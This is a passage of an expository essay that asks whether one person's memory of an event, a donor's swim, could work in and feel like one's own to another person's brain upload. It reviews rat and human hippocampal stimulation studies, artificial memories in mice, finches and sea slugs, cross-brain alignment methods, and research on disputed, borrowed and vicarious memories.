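Nearly everyone in these studies, apart from a few people blind from birth, had seen, heard and moved for years beforehand. Ada had too, so in that respect the evidence applies better to her upload than to a mind built without a past. In other respects it applies badly. The McGill students ate, smoked and felt the mattress under them, and the people in blindfolds could go to the gym. An upload without a simulated body would feel no hunger or heartbeat, unless the emulation generated phantoms of them.

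The difference in time could be even greater. The McGill students agreed to six days at most, and the longest of these blindfold studies lasted three weeks. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience more than five years of isolation in a weekend. Hallucinations that begin on the second day might ease by the second year, or they might displace whatever Ada had remembered. Researchers could not responsibly test this on humans.

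Technicians would also have remedies that no hospital has. They could pause the upload, and it would not dream as a sleeper does, because nothing would be running. They could restore it from a copy saved before the isolation began, although that would not undo what it had already gone through. They could also give it simulated surroundings, such as a shore with changing weather. If they did nothing, the upload might have been hallucinating lakes for years by the time it next recalled Ben's lake.

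## Whether a record made in one brain can work in another

The lake example assumes that a memory trace copied from Ben's brain would work in a network scanned from Ada's. A file works on two computers because both use the same format, but two people's brains develop separately and learn different things, and the neurons in one have no exact counterparts in the other. The synapses that store Ben's memory of the cold swim might hold nothing that Ada's network could use. Schechtman objected that a memory loses part of its meaning outside the life it came from, but a trace in an unusable format would have no meaning for Ada at all.

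No one has moved the memory of an event from one person to another, but researchers have sent signals from one rat's memory system into another's and have given animals memories of things that never happened to them.

### A trained rat and an untrained one

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes what is probably the nearest thing to a borrowed memory in a laboratory. At the start of each trial, a lever came out of the wall on the left or the right, and the rat pressed it. The rat then had to poke its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall. After a delay, both levers came out, and the rat earned a drop of water if it pressed the one it had not pressed before. It therefore had to remember the first lever throughout the delay, and rats made more mistakes when the delay was longer.

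Each rat had 32 fine wires in its hippocampus, half recording from an area called CA3 and half from CA1, which receives signals from CA3. The researchers used a mathematical model to predict the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. Some patterns that appeared as a rat pressed the first lever tended to precede a correct choice, and the researchers called these strong codes. They had already improved the memory of trained rats by turning each animal's strong codes into electrical pulses and sending them back into its own CA1.

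Six well-trained rats served as donors in the new experiment. The five recipients had learned to press, poke and press again, but had never waited longer than the one to three seconds it took to cross the chamber. A donor and a recipient worked at the same time in separate chambers, and the same lever came out for both. Whenever the model detected a strong code in the donor, a stimulator sent the matching pulses into the recipient's CA1 one to three seconds later, as the recipient pressed its own lever. The recipient then faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

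The researchers withheld the pulses on half of these trials. Recipients chose correctly significantly more often with the pulses than without them at all three delays, though they still did worse than fully trained rats. Pulses from two different donors helped the same recipient almost equally, and the donors' pulse patterns were very similar.

Three controls gave no significant gain:

- pulses from a version of the model with its settings scrambled;
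- the donor's pulses delivered three seconds after the lever press;
- pulses based on the recipient's own firing patterns.

The first two results show that the pattern and its timing both mattered, so electrical stimulation of the hippocampus alone was not enough. The third suggests that trained rats' patterns contained something the recipients' own patterns lacked, although Deadwyler and colleagues mention this result without giving the data.

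The researchers concluded that they had transferred a memory code rather than simply triggered a movement, because the pulses came up to 16 seconds before the choice. This timing is a reasonable argument against a direct push towards one lever. But the recipient had just pressed the same lever as the donor, so it already had the information it needed. The pulses seem to have strengthened its memory of something it had done itself.

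A more revealing test would have had the donor press the left lever while the recipient pressed the right. If the recipient had then chosen as though it had pressed the left, it would have acquired something from the donor's past. Deadwyler and colleagues do not report any such trials. Even a positive result would have shown only that "left" or "right" can be transferred, which is far less than the memory of a morning at a lake.

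### Patients and their own codes

Several of the same researchers have been developing a hippocampal prosthesis, an implant meant to support a failing memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested an approach on 14 adults who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their epilepsy, and no patient received another person's code.

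Each patient first looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the electrodes recorded. A model used these recordings to compute one fixed pattern of pulses for each category, leaving out whatever the categories had in common. In a later session, the researchers delivered a pattern for four seconds as a new picture appeared. The pattern was sometimes for the picture's category and sometimes for a different one. Fifteen to twenty minutes after the session, they began testing which pictures the patient recognised.

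The study's abstract reports significant changes in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost twice as many gains as losses. The detailed results differ slightly, showing 14 changes among 67 combinations (20.9%), of which nine were gains and five were losses. With the wrong category's pattern, there were seven gains and nine losses. Nearly all the gains from matching patterns were in the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category.

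This is weak evidence that the patterns carried specific content. Each combination included only about six or seven trials with the matching pattern, so the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. With 67 comparisons, a few would also probably look significant by chance. When Roeder and colleagues combined the categories, three patients had improved overall and four had got worse.

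They accept that the patterns were less specific than they intended. One explanation they give, which also applies to Ada and Ben, is that people notice different things in the same picture. If the picture shows a penguin on an iceberg, one person may be interested in the penguin and another in the ice. If a person's own pattern for "plant" helps him remember a plant only some of the time, a stranger's pattern for a cold swim is unlikely to work better.

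Much of the difficulty may come from the tools, however. The researchers could stimulate through at most 16 channels, and each pulse probably affected many neurons. Technicians working on an upload could adjust every synapse separately, if they knew what to change.

### Memories without a donor

Researchers can also build a simple memory from scratch. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) chose acetophenone, a chemical that smells of cherry blossom and activates a particular cluster of nerve endings in a mouse's olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. According to Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*, the researchers used mice engineered so that light would activate the nerve cells sensitive to acetophenone, and paired the light with a real shock to the feet. The mice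 later avoided the real smell, even though they had never smelled it before.

The researchers then replaced the shock too, using light to stimulate nerve fibres that run into the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Stimulating one set of fibres together with the smell cells made the mice later avoid cherry blossom, while stimulating a different set made them seek it out. The two signals had to occur together during training, as a smell and a shock must in ordinary learning.

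The artificial memory also resembled a natural one inside the brain. When researchers silenced part of the amygdala, a region important for fear, the mice stopped acting on either kind of memory. Vetere and colleagues also compared activity across 18 brain regions and found a correlation of 0.77 between mice with the real memory and mice with the artificial one. But the correlation was 0.80 between mice that had received only the smell and mice that had received only the light, with nothing to associate with either, so the 0.77 mainly shows that the light imitated the smell well. A later study, *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, supports this. After light on a similar smell channel was paired with a sweet food pellet, mice came to prefer real acetophenone to another odour.

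Vetere and colleagues describe the memory in their mice as forming without experience, but this is true only in that there was no odour and no shock. The mice may have experienced the light as a smell and the second signal as unpleasant. If so, they were remembering an episode they had lived through, just as Ada's upload might remember the replay of Ben's recorded swim.

The method works in different mice because the early stages of smell are organised alike in all of them. Researchers can find the channel for cherry blossom without knowing anything about a particular mouse's past. This is encouraging for Ben's recording, which enters the upload where Ada's sensory nerves did, but less so for his memory trace, which lies much deeper in the brain, where personal history has had more influence.

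Young male zebra finches normally memorise their father's song and then practise until they can copy it. In TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?*, Wenchan Zhao and Todd Roberts describe using light to activate a pathway between a hearing area and a song area in young birds' brains. Birds that received long pulses grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and birds that received short pulses sang abnormally short ones. According to UT Southwestern's *Implanted memories teach birds a song* (2019), these birds had never been taught by their fathers. If the researchers cut the pathway after a bird had learned from a tutor, the bird could still sing the song, so the memory must have been stored somewhere else.

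The finches received only the length of a syllable. They still had to learn the pitch and order of the notes, and nothing suggests that they remembered hearing a song. Roberts said that his team was "a long way" from teaching a bird its whole song with this method.

Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory gave mice a false memory, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). The researchers let the mice explore a cage and marked the neurons that became active there. In a second cage, they used light to reactivate those neurons while giving the mice a shock. Back in the first cage, where nothing bad had happened, the mice were afraid. The false memory involved a recognisable place, but the mice knew that place from their own visit.

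### RNA from sea slugs

Another experiment did use donors, but it transferred a chemical from them rather than a pattern of activity. A sea slug called *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon, a fleshy spout, when something touches it. After repeated shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for much longer, which is called sensitisation. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) shocked slugs over two days and extracted RNA from their nervous systems. RNA is a molecule that helps cells use their genes. The researchers then injected it into slugs that had never been shocked.

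A day later, seven slugs given RNA from shocked donors withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with about five seconds for seven slugs given RNA from unshocked donors. A drug that blocks one kind of chemical change to DNA eliminated the effect. RNA from shocked slugs also made sensory neurons in a dish fire more readily.

The researchers took this as support for the idea that memories depend on lasting changes in how cells use their genes. That interpretation is disputed, since most neuroscientists place long-term memory mainly at the synapses. David Glanzman, who worked on the slug experiment, co-wrote a review of the dispute, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019). He and his co-authors say that there is still no conclusive proof that synapses store long-term memory, but little evidence that any other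 mechanism is sufficient by itself, especially in mammals.

Whichever side is right about memory storage, the slugs did not receive the memory of an event. A sensitised slug reacts more strongly to touch in general, and need not associate the touch with any earlier event. The closest human equivalent would be a drug that left Ada's upload nervous for a week. Each injection also combined RNA from four or five donors, so even if it had contained the memory of an episode, no one could have told which donor it came from.

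### Translating between two brains

If technicians can't copy Ben's pattern directly, perhaps they can translate it. Haxby and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2011, and *Hyperalignment*, a later article, explains it. Researchers scan several people as they respond to the same things. The scanner measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, so each person's response at a given moment is a list of numbers, one for each block. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per block.

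The fine pattern of activity differs from person to person, but the distances between the points representing each person's responses are much more alike. If Ben's response to a dog is closer to his response to a wolf than to his response to a hammer, the same is probably true of Ada. The method rotates each person's set of points, and reflects it if necessary, until the sets match as well as possible. This preserves the distances between each person's responses.

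Suppose that *R* is the rotation that takes Ben's patterns into the common space and *S* is the one that takes Ada's there. A rotation can be undone, and the symbol *S*ᵀ stands for Ada's rotation in reverse. If *b* is a pattern in Ben's brain, its counterpart in Ada's is then

*b* × *R* × *S*ᵀ.

Technicians would move Ben's pattern into the common space and from there into Ada's brain. They would need a separate rotation for each person, which they could find only by comparing that person's responses with other people's.

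The common space is useful for more than pictures. In *Aligning Brains into a Shared Space Improves Their Alignment with Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues (2025) report that brain activity corresponds better to the internal workings of these models once researchers have aligned the brains with one another.

The hippocampus is a harder test because it seems to assign neurons to places almost at random. Knowing which neuron fires near the start of a maze in one rat doesn't help us predict which neuron will do so in another. Chen, Manning and van der Meer asked whether the relation between two experiences might still be similar across rats in *Between-subject prediction reveals a shared representational geometry in the rodent hippocampus*. Similarly, two libraries can shelve a novel in different places but both keep its sequel two shelves down. Someone who learned this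 rule in the first library, and knew where the second kept the novel, could find the sequel there.

The researchers aligned the brain activity of two rats that had each run down both the left and right arms of a T-shaped maze. They worked out how the first rat's activity changed from the left arm to the right, then applied the same change to the second rat's left-arm activity to predict its right-arm activity. The predictions were better than chance. *A universal hippocampal memory code across animals and environments* likewise found that the hippocampal activity related to a task had a similar structure in different animals.

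Predictions from another rat were better than chance but still far too inaccurate to install a memory. In one set of data, their typical error was 444, compared with 131 for predictions from the same rat's other runs. Those figures come from an analysis that used the second rat's runs on the right to align the two animals. When Chen and colleagues left out all of those runs, the error rose to 1,963. Including a single run brought it down to 810.

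The case with the runs left out is most like Ada's. Technicians could show the same faces and play the same songs to her upload and Ben's, and use the responses to align the two networks for those experiences. Ada never swam, so they would have to use how her network represents baths, cold rain and walking on a beach to guess how it would represent swimming. They could improve the guess by first playing Ben's recorded swim to her upload, but it would then have had something like a swim of its own before it received Ben's memory.

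Alignment also compares activity, while a memory trace is whatever lets that activity happen again. Even with a perfect translation of what Ben's brain did in the water, technicians would still have to find changes to Ada's synapses that would make her network produce the equivalent activity in response to a cue, without damaging the memories already stored there.

### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

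Ada's own memories don't raise these problems, because the scan copies them along with the rest of her brain. To transfer Ben's memory of one swim, technicians have to find it in his brain, and they probably have to understand how it is encoded to make it work in Ada's network.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how far memories can be read from a brain's structure. Their example of a preserved brain was one fixed by chemicals and cold with its fine structure intact. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that someone could in principle read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static map of a whole brain down to its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed.

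Respondents gave a median estimate of 41% for the probability that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few seem to have had a figure near the middle in mind. The median was 30% among specialists in memory traces and 50% among the other neuroscientists, a difference that could be due to chance.

Respondents' median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation would reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour if researchers had only a map of that animal's brain and general recordings from its species. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal's brain cells while it was alive. Respondents thought there was an even chance of a human emulation by about 2125.

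These numbers describe opinions, and only 7% to 12% of the people invited took part. One of the three researchers works for a foundation that promotes the preservation of bodies, which calls for some caution, although the invitation did not mention preservation. The survey did not ask separately about episodic memory. Its examples of a non-trivial memory were things like a password or a route through a maze, and a person can know either without remembering learning it.

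Asked what might be needed besides the map to read a memory, 46.5% of respondents chose measurements of changing brain activity, the most common answer, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. If that 43% are right, technicians might need to know a good deal about Ben's experiences and mental states before they could read his memory of Gwen on the jetty. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that biologists know how groups of three letters in DNA specify the parts of a protein, but nobody knows what feature of a synapse, if any, plays a comparable role in memory.

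Writing memories into a brain is even less advanced than reading them. Abraham and colleagues describe a test called mimicry: if synaptic changes are enough for a memory, making the same changes in an animal that never had the experience should give it the same memory. They found very little evidence that anyone can do this. In the closest attempt, researchers weakened synapses and then strengthened them again to restore a fear, but the animals had already learned that fear from experience.

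### What would count as transferring an episode

A convincing experiment would begin with an event that happened once, to the donor alone. Suppose twenty rats each visit a large arena once and find food in different places. One finds a nut under a lemon-scented cup in the north corner, and another finds a raisin under a mint-scented cup by the east wall. Researchers then copy the relevant brain changes from each donor into a rat that has never seen the arena. If the transfer works, each recipient should search where its own donor found food and prefer the right scent on its first visit. Nervousness, hunger or a general improvement in memory could not produce twenty different searches that each match a different donor's experience.

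The researchers would have to make the changes without giving the recipient an experience in the process. If they stimulated an awake rat, it might learn from the stimulation, as Vetere's mice did. They could anaesthetise the rat or, with an upload, edit the network while it was paused.

Success with rats would show that a particular event in one animal's past could guide another animal. It would not show whether the recipient recalled a scene or only had an urge to visit the north corner. With an upload, researchers could ask. Technicians might give Ben's trace to one copy of Ada's upload and another swimmer's trace to a second copy, then have both questioned by someone who knew nothing about either swim. They could check what the first copy said about the jetty, the weather and the point where Ben turned back against a film of his swim that the upload had never seen.

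Ben's mistakes would be especially useful for tracing where the upload's memories came from. Suppose he remembers Gwen in a red coat, while the film shows that it was green. If the upload also recalls a red coat, it very likely got this from Ben's memory rather than from the lake, the film or a lucky guess. To find out how much the upload had added, technicians could give the same trace to uploads of several other people. If all of them described the red coat but each saw a different sky, the coat probably came from Ben and the skies from their own lives.

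## What makes a remembered experience feel like one's own

If the copied trace of Ben's swim worked, Ada's upload would recall grey water, a jetty and a turn towards the shore. It might feel that it had been there itself, or that it was remembering somebody else's experience. People seldom notice this sense of ownership, because it comes with nearly everything they remember. But they can lack it about their own past, and they can have it about things that happened to someone else or never happened. This evidence suggests that Thomas Reid was wrong to think that it must come with every memory, and that nobody could remember an event without being convinced that he had existed at the time.

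### A patient whose past felt like someone else's

In 2002 a car hit a 43-year-old electronics engineer, whom Klein and Nichols call R.B., while he was riding his bicycle. He broke several ribs and his pelvis, a lung collapsed, and he injured his head. Afterwards he had some trouble with attention and language and could not remember the days around the accident. He could remember his earlier life, but about two months after leaving hospital, when he was no longer taking pain medication, he reported that he did not "own" those memories.

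R.B. could picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he had a sense of being there. Yet he felt as if he were imagining something his parents had described from their own college days. A childhood scene on a beach was like "a photo of someone else's vacation". Other people confirmed the events that Klein and Nichols were able to check. R.B. never really doubted that the scenes came from his own life, but he accepted this as a reasonable conclusion rather than feeling it.

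The problem affected only remembered scenes from before the accident. R.B.'s newer memories felt like his own, and so did his knowledge that he had a degree from MIT. He knew what sort of person he was and could plan for the future. He was not sad about losing the ability to walk, because it seemed to him that someone else had once walked and that he was learning for the first time.

The feeling came back slowly and in no obvious order. R.B. would think of something in his past and suddenly feel that he had done it, while a closely connected memory still seemed foreign. After about eight months all of his memories felt like his own again.

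Klein and Nichols concluded that ordinary recollection has two components, one that supplies the scene and one that adds the sense that "I" was the person in it. They illustrate this use of "I" with a man called Hector, who learns that a bear is about to attack Hector but will not run unless he also thinks, "I am Hector." Similarly, R.B. could represent that R.B. had been on the beach, but something stopped him from representing in the usual way that *he* had been there. Klein and Nichols could not explain why the second component worked for R.B.'s new memories but failed for his old ones.

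They also used the case to answer Schechtman, who had argued that a quasi-memory must either be a delusion or presuppose personal identity. R.B.'s memory of the beach was accurate, and he believed nothing false about it, so it was not a delusion. He regarded the child on the beach as a separate person, much as he regarded his mother, so the memory did not presuppose that he was that child.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can remove the "I" from a memory and keep the scene accurate. It is less help with Schechtman's other worry, that a memory loses its content when it leaves the life it came from. R.B. recalled the beach with the same brain that had experienced it, and he still knew who everyone was. A copy of Ben's trace in Ada's upload would have neither advantage.

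### What R.B. had lost

Roache doubts that R.B. had ordinary memories that lacked only a sense of ownership. R.B. compared them to imagining, to a photograph and to what he knew of the American Civil War, and none of these feels like remembering. When he said that the beach scene "was not my memory", he might have meant that it was a memory but not his, or that it was not a memory at all. Perhaps his recollections did not feel like memories, which would explain why they did not feel like memories of his own life.

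Something similar happens in cryptomnesia, when people mistake a memory for a new idea. George Harrison reused the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", and the judge in the copyright case accepted that he had not done so consciously. Roache does not think that R.B. had cryptomnesia, but the comparison shows how a real memory might feel like something newly imagined.

She also points out that R.B. might have gained a strange feeling instead of losing a normal one. People with schizophrenia sometimes report that their actions are not their own. The most influential view is that their experience contains something healthy people's experience lacks.

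Klein (2016) replied to Roache in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* with more of R.B.'s words. R.B. had said that recalling his old life was like watching a film about himself that he had not made. Klein argued that, on Roache's account, a huge number of imaginings must have turned into memories within a few months, which no neurologist has ever seen. He added that witnesses had confirmed many of the events R.B. had supposedly imagined.

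This reply only partly answers Roache, who accepted that the scenes were real memories and claimed only that they did not feel like memories. Witnesses who confirm that R.B. went to the beach cannot tell us what it was like for him to recall it. By 2016 Klein had also moved closer to her position. He now held that the content the brain retrieves is not yet a memory, and becomes a recollection only when a feeling of ownership accompanies it. If so, R.B.'s scenes were not full recollections until the feeling returned, and someone who lost the feeling would naturally say that the scenes no longer seemed like memories.

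Jordi Fernández explains what was missing differently in *The experience of ownership in memory*. He notes that R.B. described the beach as a scene "of me" and spoke of reliving his time at MIT, so R.B. seems to have kept the feeling that he was the person who had been there. According to Fernández, R.B. lost the feeling that the scene matched the past. This would explain R.B.'s comparisons, because someone can look at a photograph, or imagine a scene from a description, without feeling that it once took place. Fernández defended the same account in *The ownership of memories* (2023).

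Trakas (2021), in *The sense of mineness in personal memory*, objects that he left out the remarks that fit his account worst. R.B. also said of his past that "none of it was 'me'", and that it "wasn't 'me'" who used to walk. These remarks sound much more like a lost sense of being the same person. Gentry (2021), in *Special Attention to the Self*, suggests another mechanism. Information about ourselves normally attracts our attention, and R.B. may have lost the feeling of ownership because his old memories no longer did.

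R.B.'s reports are not enough to determine which account is right. Everything known about the feeling comes from what one man told one group of researchers during a temporary condition. They had more than twenty pages of transcripts but published only selected passages. Trakas notes that they do not seem to have tested him thoroughly, and that one remark about MIT appears in two versions, only one of which mentions reliving the scene. Fernández's argument depends partly on that detail.

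Two older cases that Klein and Nichols mention are not very similar to the one they report. One patient thought the interviewer had told him things that he had just told the interviewer. The other had lost his past and relearned it from conversations and photographs, so it understandably felt second-hand. Klein found a closer parallel in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. In its acute phase, some say their memories feel like alien intrusions. It is therefore fairly likely that people can recall their own past without feeling that it is theirs, but it is much less clear what the missing feeling consists of.

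### Twins who remember the same accident

The opposite mistake, remembering someone else's experience as one's own, is easier to study because it is more common. In *Twins dispute memory ownership*, Sheen, Kemp and Rubin (2001) interviewed 20 pairs of same-sex adult twins. They gave each pair 45 words, such as "bicycle" and "holiday", and asked for a memory that went with each. The interviews produced 36 memories that both twins claimed or that each attributed to the other. The twins discovered 21 of these disagreements during the interview, often to their surprise.

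Identical twins, aged 54, argued about a roller skate that had lost a wheel when they were eight or nine. Each was sure she had fallen and her sister had skated home to fetch their mother. They agreed it had happened on an old tennis court, and one supported her claim by describing the bumpy, grassy surface. Such details could not settle the argument, because both had been there.

The researchers then asked 40 other pairs whether they knew of any memories like this, and 26 did. Twins rated their disputed memories as more vivid and more emotional than undisputed ones, with a stronger sense of recollection. People are unlikely to keep arguing about dull events, so these ratings do not show that vivid memories are more likely to be false. But at least one twin in each dispute was wrong about who had done what, and having a vivid memory did not prevent the mistake.

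Asking parents did not help much. Six parents each described ten events that had happened to only one of their twins. The twins disputed two of these 60 events, and in ten other cases they agreed with each other but not with their parent. Siblings and friends also had disputed memories, but less often than twins. Twins may have more disputes because they share more experiences, or because they have more chances to find out that they disagree.

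Sheen, Kemp and Rubin, in *Disputes over memory ownership* (2006), later analysed 77 disputed memories and found that people tended to choose the more flattering role:

| What happened | Disputed memories | Claimed for oneself | Attributed to the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfortune, such as treading on a nail | 34 | 27 | 4 |
| Wrongdoing, such as stealing sweets | 21 | 3 | 15 |
| Achievement, such as winning a spelling prize | 10 | 10 | 0 |

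The remaining misfortunes and wrongdoings were uncertain or claimed both ways, and a few events counted as both misfortune and wrongdoing. In one case, each of two twin brothers remembered the other putting Monopoly money in the church collection plate. Most of the disputed events were of middling importance. The twins didn't dispute trivial remarks such as "pass the salt", which people forget, or hospital visits, which leave records and scars.

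Most of these people were at the event, or had at least grown up in the same house. A twin who watched her sister fall already remembers the tennis court and only has to swap the two roles. Ada's upload has no memory of its own from the lake, so other kinds of borrowing may be a better guide to how Ben's swim would feel.

### Stories that people take over

Some people borrow memories on purpose. *Borrowing Personal Memories* (Brown, Croft Caderao and colleagues, 2015) surveyed college students about telling other people's experiences as their own. SBS's *Some of your best anecdotes are probably stolen* reports that 46% of the 447 students admitted doing this, and 32% had added details from someone else's story to one of their own. The most common motive was to make the experience a lasting part of their life story. Others wanted to keep a conversation going, look good, or avoid explaining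 whose story it was.

A student who borrows an anecdote usually knows, at least at first, that it is not hers, so the borrowing is not yet an error of memory. But a substantial share of the students surveyed were unsure whether some experience had happened to them or to someone else. Repeated telling could cause this confusion by making the scene familiar while the original speaker fades from memory. The survey cannot show that it did. It relied on the students' honesty, and later research found that older adults report less borrowing.

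In experiments, people have added details supplied by others to memories of their own lives. In *Social contagion of autobiographical memories* (2017), participants discussed events from their lives with confederates working for the researchers, and the confederates slipped in new details. When the participants later recalled the events alone, 30% included at least one of these details. As many as 90% included a detail from a confederate's script that the confederate had not mentioned. The 90% figure is hard to interpret because many of those details may have been true.

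The neurologist Oliver Sacks clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house in London during the Second World War, with his father working a pump and his brothers carrying buckets of water. Years later his brother Michael told him that they had both been away at school. Their older brother David had described the fire in a letter that enthralled the young Sacks. As Roache recounts, Sacks must have built the scene from the letter and later mistaken it for his own memory.

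Researchers can produce such memories deliberately. Hyman and Pentland used a made-up story in which the participant, at age five, knocked over a punch bowl at a wedding and soaked the bride's parents. They asked half the participants to imagine how it might have happened. Medical News Today describes a study by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, which found that more than half of people are likely to believe an invented childhood event happened after hearing about it repeatedly. Only about 30% seemed to remember the event, while another 23% accepted that it had happened without clearly remembering it.

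This distinction explains why some published success rates are so high. Shaw and Porter reported false memories in 70% of their participants, but the figure fell to 26% when other researchers applied stricter criteria to the same data. Another 43% accepted the event but said they did not remember it. Suggestion therefore seems to produce something like a memory in roughly a quarter to a third of people under favourable conditions. Researchers also choose events that could plausibly have happened to the participant. An upload that knew Ada had never swum would have a strong reason to reject the swim, if that knowledge affected how the swim felt.

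### Memories that people no longer believe

As a child, Trakas had a vivid memory of the tango composer Enrique Discépolo having dinner with her and her parents. In the memory, he sat in a particular chair near a corner of the room. Her parents eventually convinced her that the dinner had not happened, since Discépolo had died decades before she was born. She went on recalling it as part of her own past until she was about twenty, although she knew it was impossible.

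Trakas reports that it is fairly common to remember something you no longer believe happened. When Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey surveyed more than 1,500 students in 2010, over 20% described such a memory. On average, these memories were about as vivid and emotional as believed ones, and gave a similar sense of reliving the event. The students did not rate ownership directly, and the disbelieved memories had weaker connections to the rest of their lives. But Sacks wrote that the bomb still seemed "as intensely my own, as before" after he learned the truth.

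Trakas regards such memories as the main objection to Fernández's account. She argues that if ownership is the feeling that a memory matches the past, it should disappear when a person learns that the event never happened. Fernández could answer that a memory may go on seeming to match the past after the person has stopped believing it, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Trakas assumes that her new belief changed how the dinner seemed in memory, but it may have changed only what she thought about it.

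Either way, correcting the upload's beliefs might not change how the swim felt. It might accept the evidence of Ben's medical records, the film of his swim and the log of the copying, and still feel that it had been in the water.

### Memories of other people's lives

People with a vicarious memory know that they are recalling someone else's life. Pillemer and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, asked college students for a memory they had told a friend and one the friend had told them. Students rated their own memories higher for vividness, emotion, visual quality and physical reactions, but the overall pattern of ratings was similar for both. *Vicarious and autobiographical memory*, which compared very positive and very negative memories in 142 students, also found that vicarious and personal memories had a lot in common. Vicarious memories influenced the students' decisions, though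 less than personal ones did.

In *A framework for vicarious and collective memory, future projections and narrative identity*, Thomsen, Fivush and colleagues (2025) group vicarious memories with memories that a community shares. They argue that people use both to understand others and, through them, themselves. For example, an aunt told Thomsen that other Danes had ostracised Thomsen's grandmother for dating a German soldier during the occupation. Thomsen remembers the story, and it affects how she sees her grandmother, her family and her country.

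Other research suggests that people organise memories of other people's lives much as they organise their own. When older adults recalled events from their children's lives, an especially large number came from the child's adolescence and early adulthood, as happens when people recall their own lives.

Thomsen and colleagues say that people experience these memories as "mine" in the sense that the memories concern *my* grandmother or *my* country. This differs from the sense of ownership that R.B. lost, since Thomsen does not feel that she herself dated the soldier. An upload could similarly feel close to Ben and treasure the story of his swim while always thinking of it as Ben's.

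Bluck and Lind, in *Making You My Own* (2024), think vicarious memories differ more sharply from personal ones. Bluck remembers having tea with her mother around 1970, with rain on the windows and delicate cakes on the table. Her mother told her that, as a girl, she visited an aunt in a smart hotel and wasn't allowed into the suite because she wasn't wearing gloves. The tea is Bluck's own episodic memory. What she knows about the hotel may be semantic memory, facts learned in conversation, although a listener sometimes gets a faint sense of what it was like to be there. Bluck and Lind also believe that people form vicarious memories only of those they feel close to, whereas Thomsen and colleagues allow other sources.

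*Remembering in Someone Else's Shoes*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that empathy turns a story into a vicarious memory. Drawing on the philosopher Edith Stein, it says a listener first notices the speaker's emotion, then imagines the experience from the speaker's point of view, and finally steps back and stores what she has grasped as the speaker's experience. A listener who never enters the speaker's point of view keeps only the facts. This could explain why some stories become vivid scenes and why the speaker's importance to the listener seems to matter. But people also hear the stories of those they love more often and in more detail, which might have the same effect. The abstract offers no experiment to separate these explanations.

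If it is right, Ben's diary could give Ada's upload a vivid memory clearly labelled as Ben's, provided the upload cared enough about him to imagine the swim from his perspective. The copied trace would come without that label. The upload would first notice the cold, and it would have no memory of being told about the swim.

### How the swim would feel to Ada's upload

On the two-component account, the sense of ownership comes from a process in the remembering mind. The scan copied that process from Ada, and every first-person scene it received during her life had been her own, so it would probably treat Ben's swim the same way.

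Other accounts give some reason for doubt. If Gentry is right, the swim might feel foreign because its most personal details, such as Gwen's face, would mean nothing to the upload and not stand out. If Roache is right about R.B., a patchy copy might feel like something the upload had imagined. Fernández's account seems to imply that the swim would feel like the upload's own as long as the copied trace still presented it as something that had really happened.

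A good copy would most likely feel like the upload's own memory from the start, and for some time after the upload learned where it came from. This is only a moderately confident guess, because no one in these studies received another person's memory trace. Sacks and the students built their borrowed scenes in their own minds, out of familiar material. The feeling might also change with time. R.B. regained his memories one by one. If an upload often recalled the swim, the memory might come to feel more like its own, or the upload might gradually stop feeling that it had been there.

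Ada's memories of her own childhood could have the opposite problem. If the scan slightly damaged the process that adds the sense of ownership, the upload might recall the fall from the apple tree perfectly but feel that it had happened to some other girl. The upload could still be Ada, just as R.B. was still the child on the beach after his memory of it stopped feeling like his own. A strong sense of ownership would not show that the upload was Ada, since two uploads from the same scan would both have it.

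Most people can rely on the feeling of ownership because nearly all the scenes they recall from the inside come from their own lives. The feeling does not detect who had the original experience, so an upload with memories from donors cannot rely on it in the same way. If its technicians found the process that adds the feeling, they could switch it off for the apple tree memory and leave it on for the swim without altering either scene. The upload would then feel certain that it had swum in the lake and that someone else had fallen out of the tree.

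## How an uploaded mind may treat memories of a life it did not live

Ada's upload cannot tell from the sense of ownership whose past it is recalling, so it has to decide on other grounds how to regard each memory. The swim was Ben's, and the only question is what the upload should do with the memory. Ada's fall from the apple tree is a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether the upload is Ada.

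### Three answers about Ada's childhood

The philosopher Eric Olson explains why people expect to survive uploading. The upload's beliefs, memories and tastes resemble Ada's and come from hers, much as Ada's on Tuesday came from those she had on Monday. If this psychological continuity is what keeps a person in existence, the upload is Ada and is the one who fell out of the tree.

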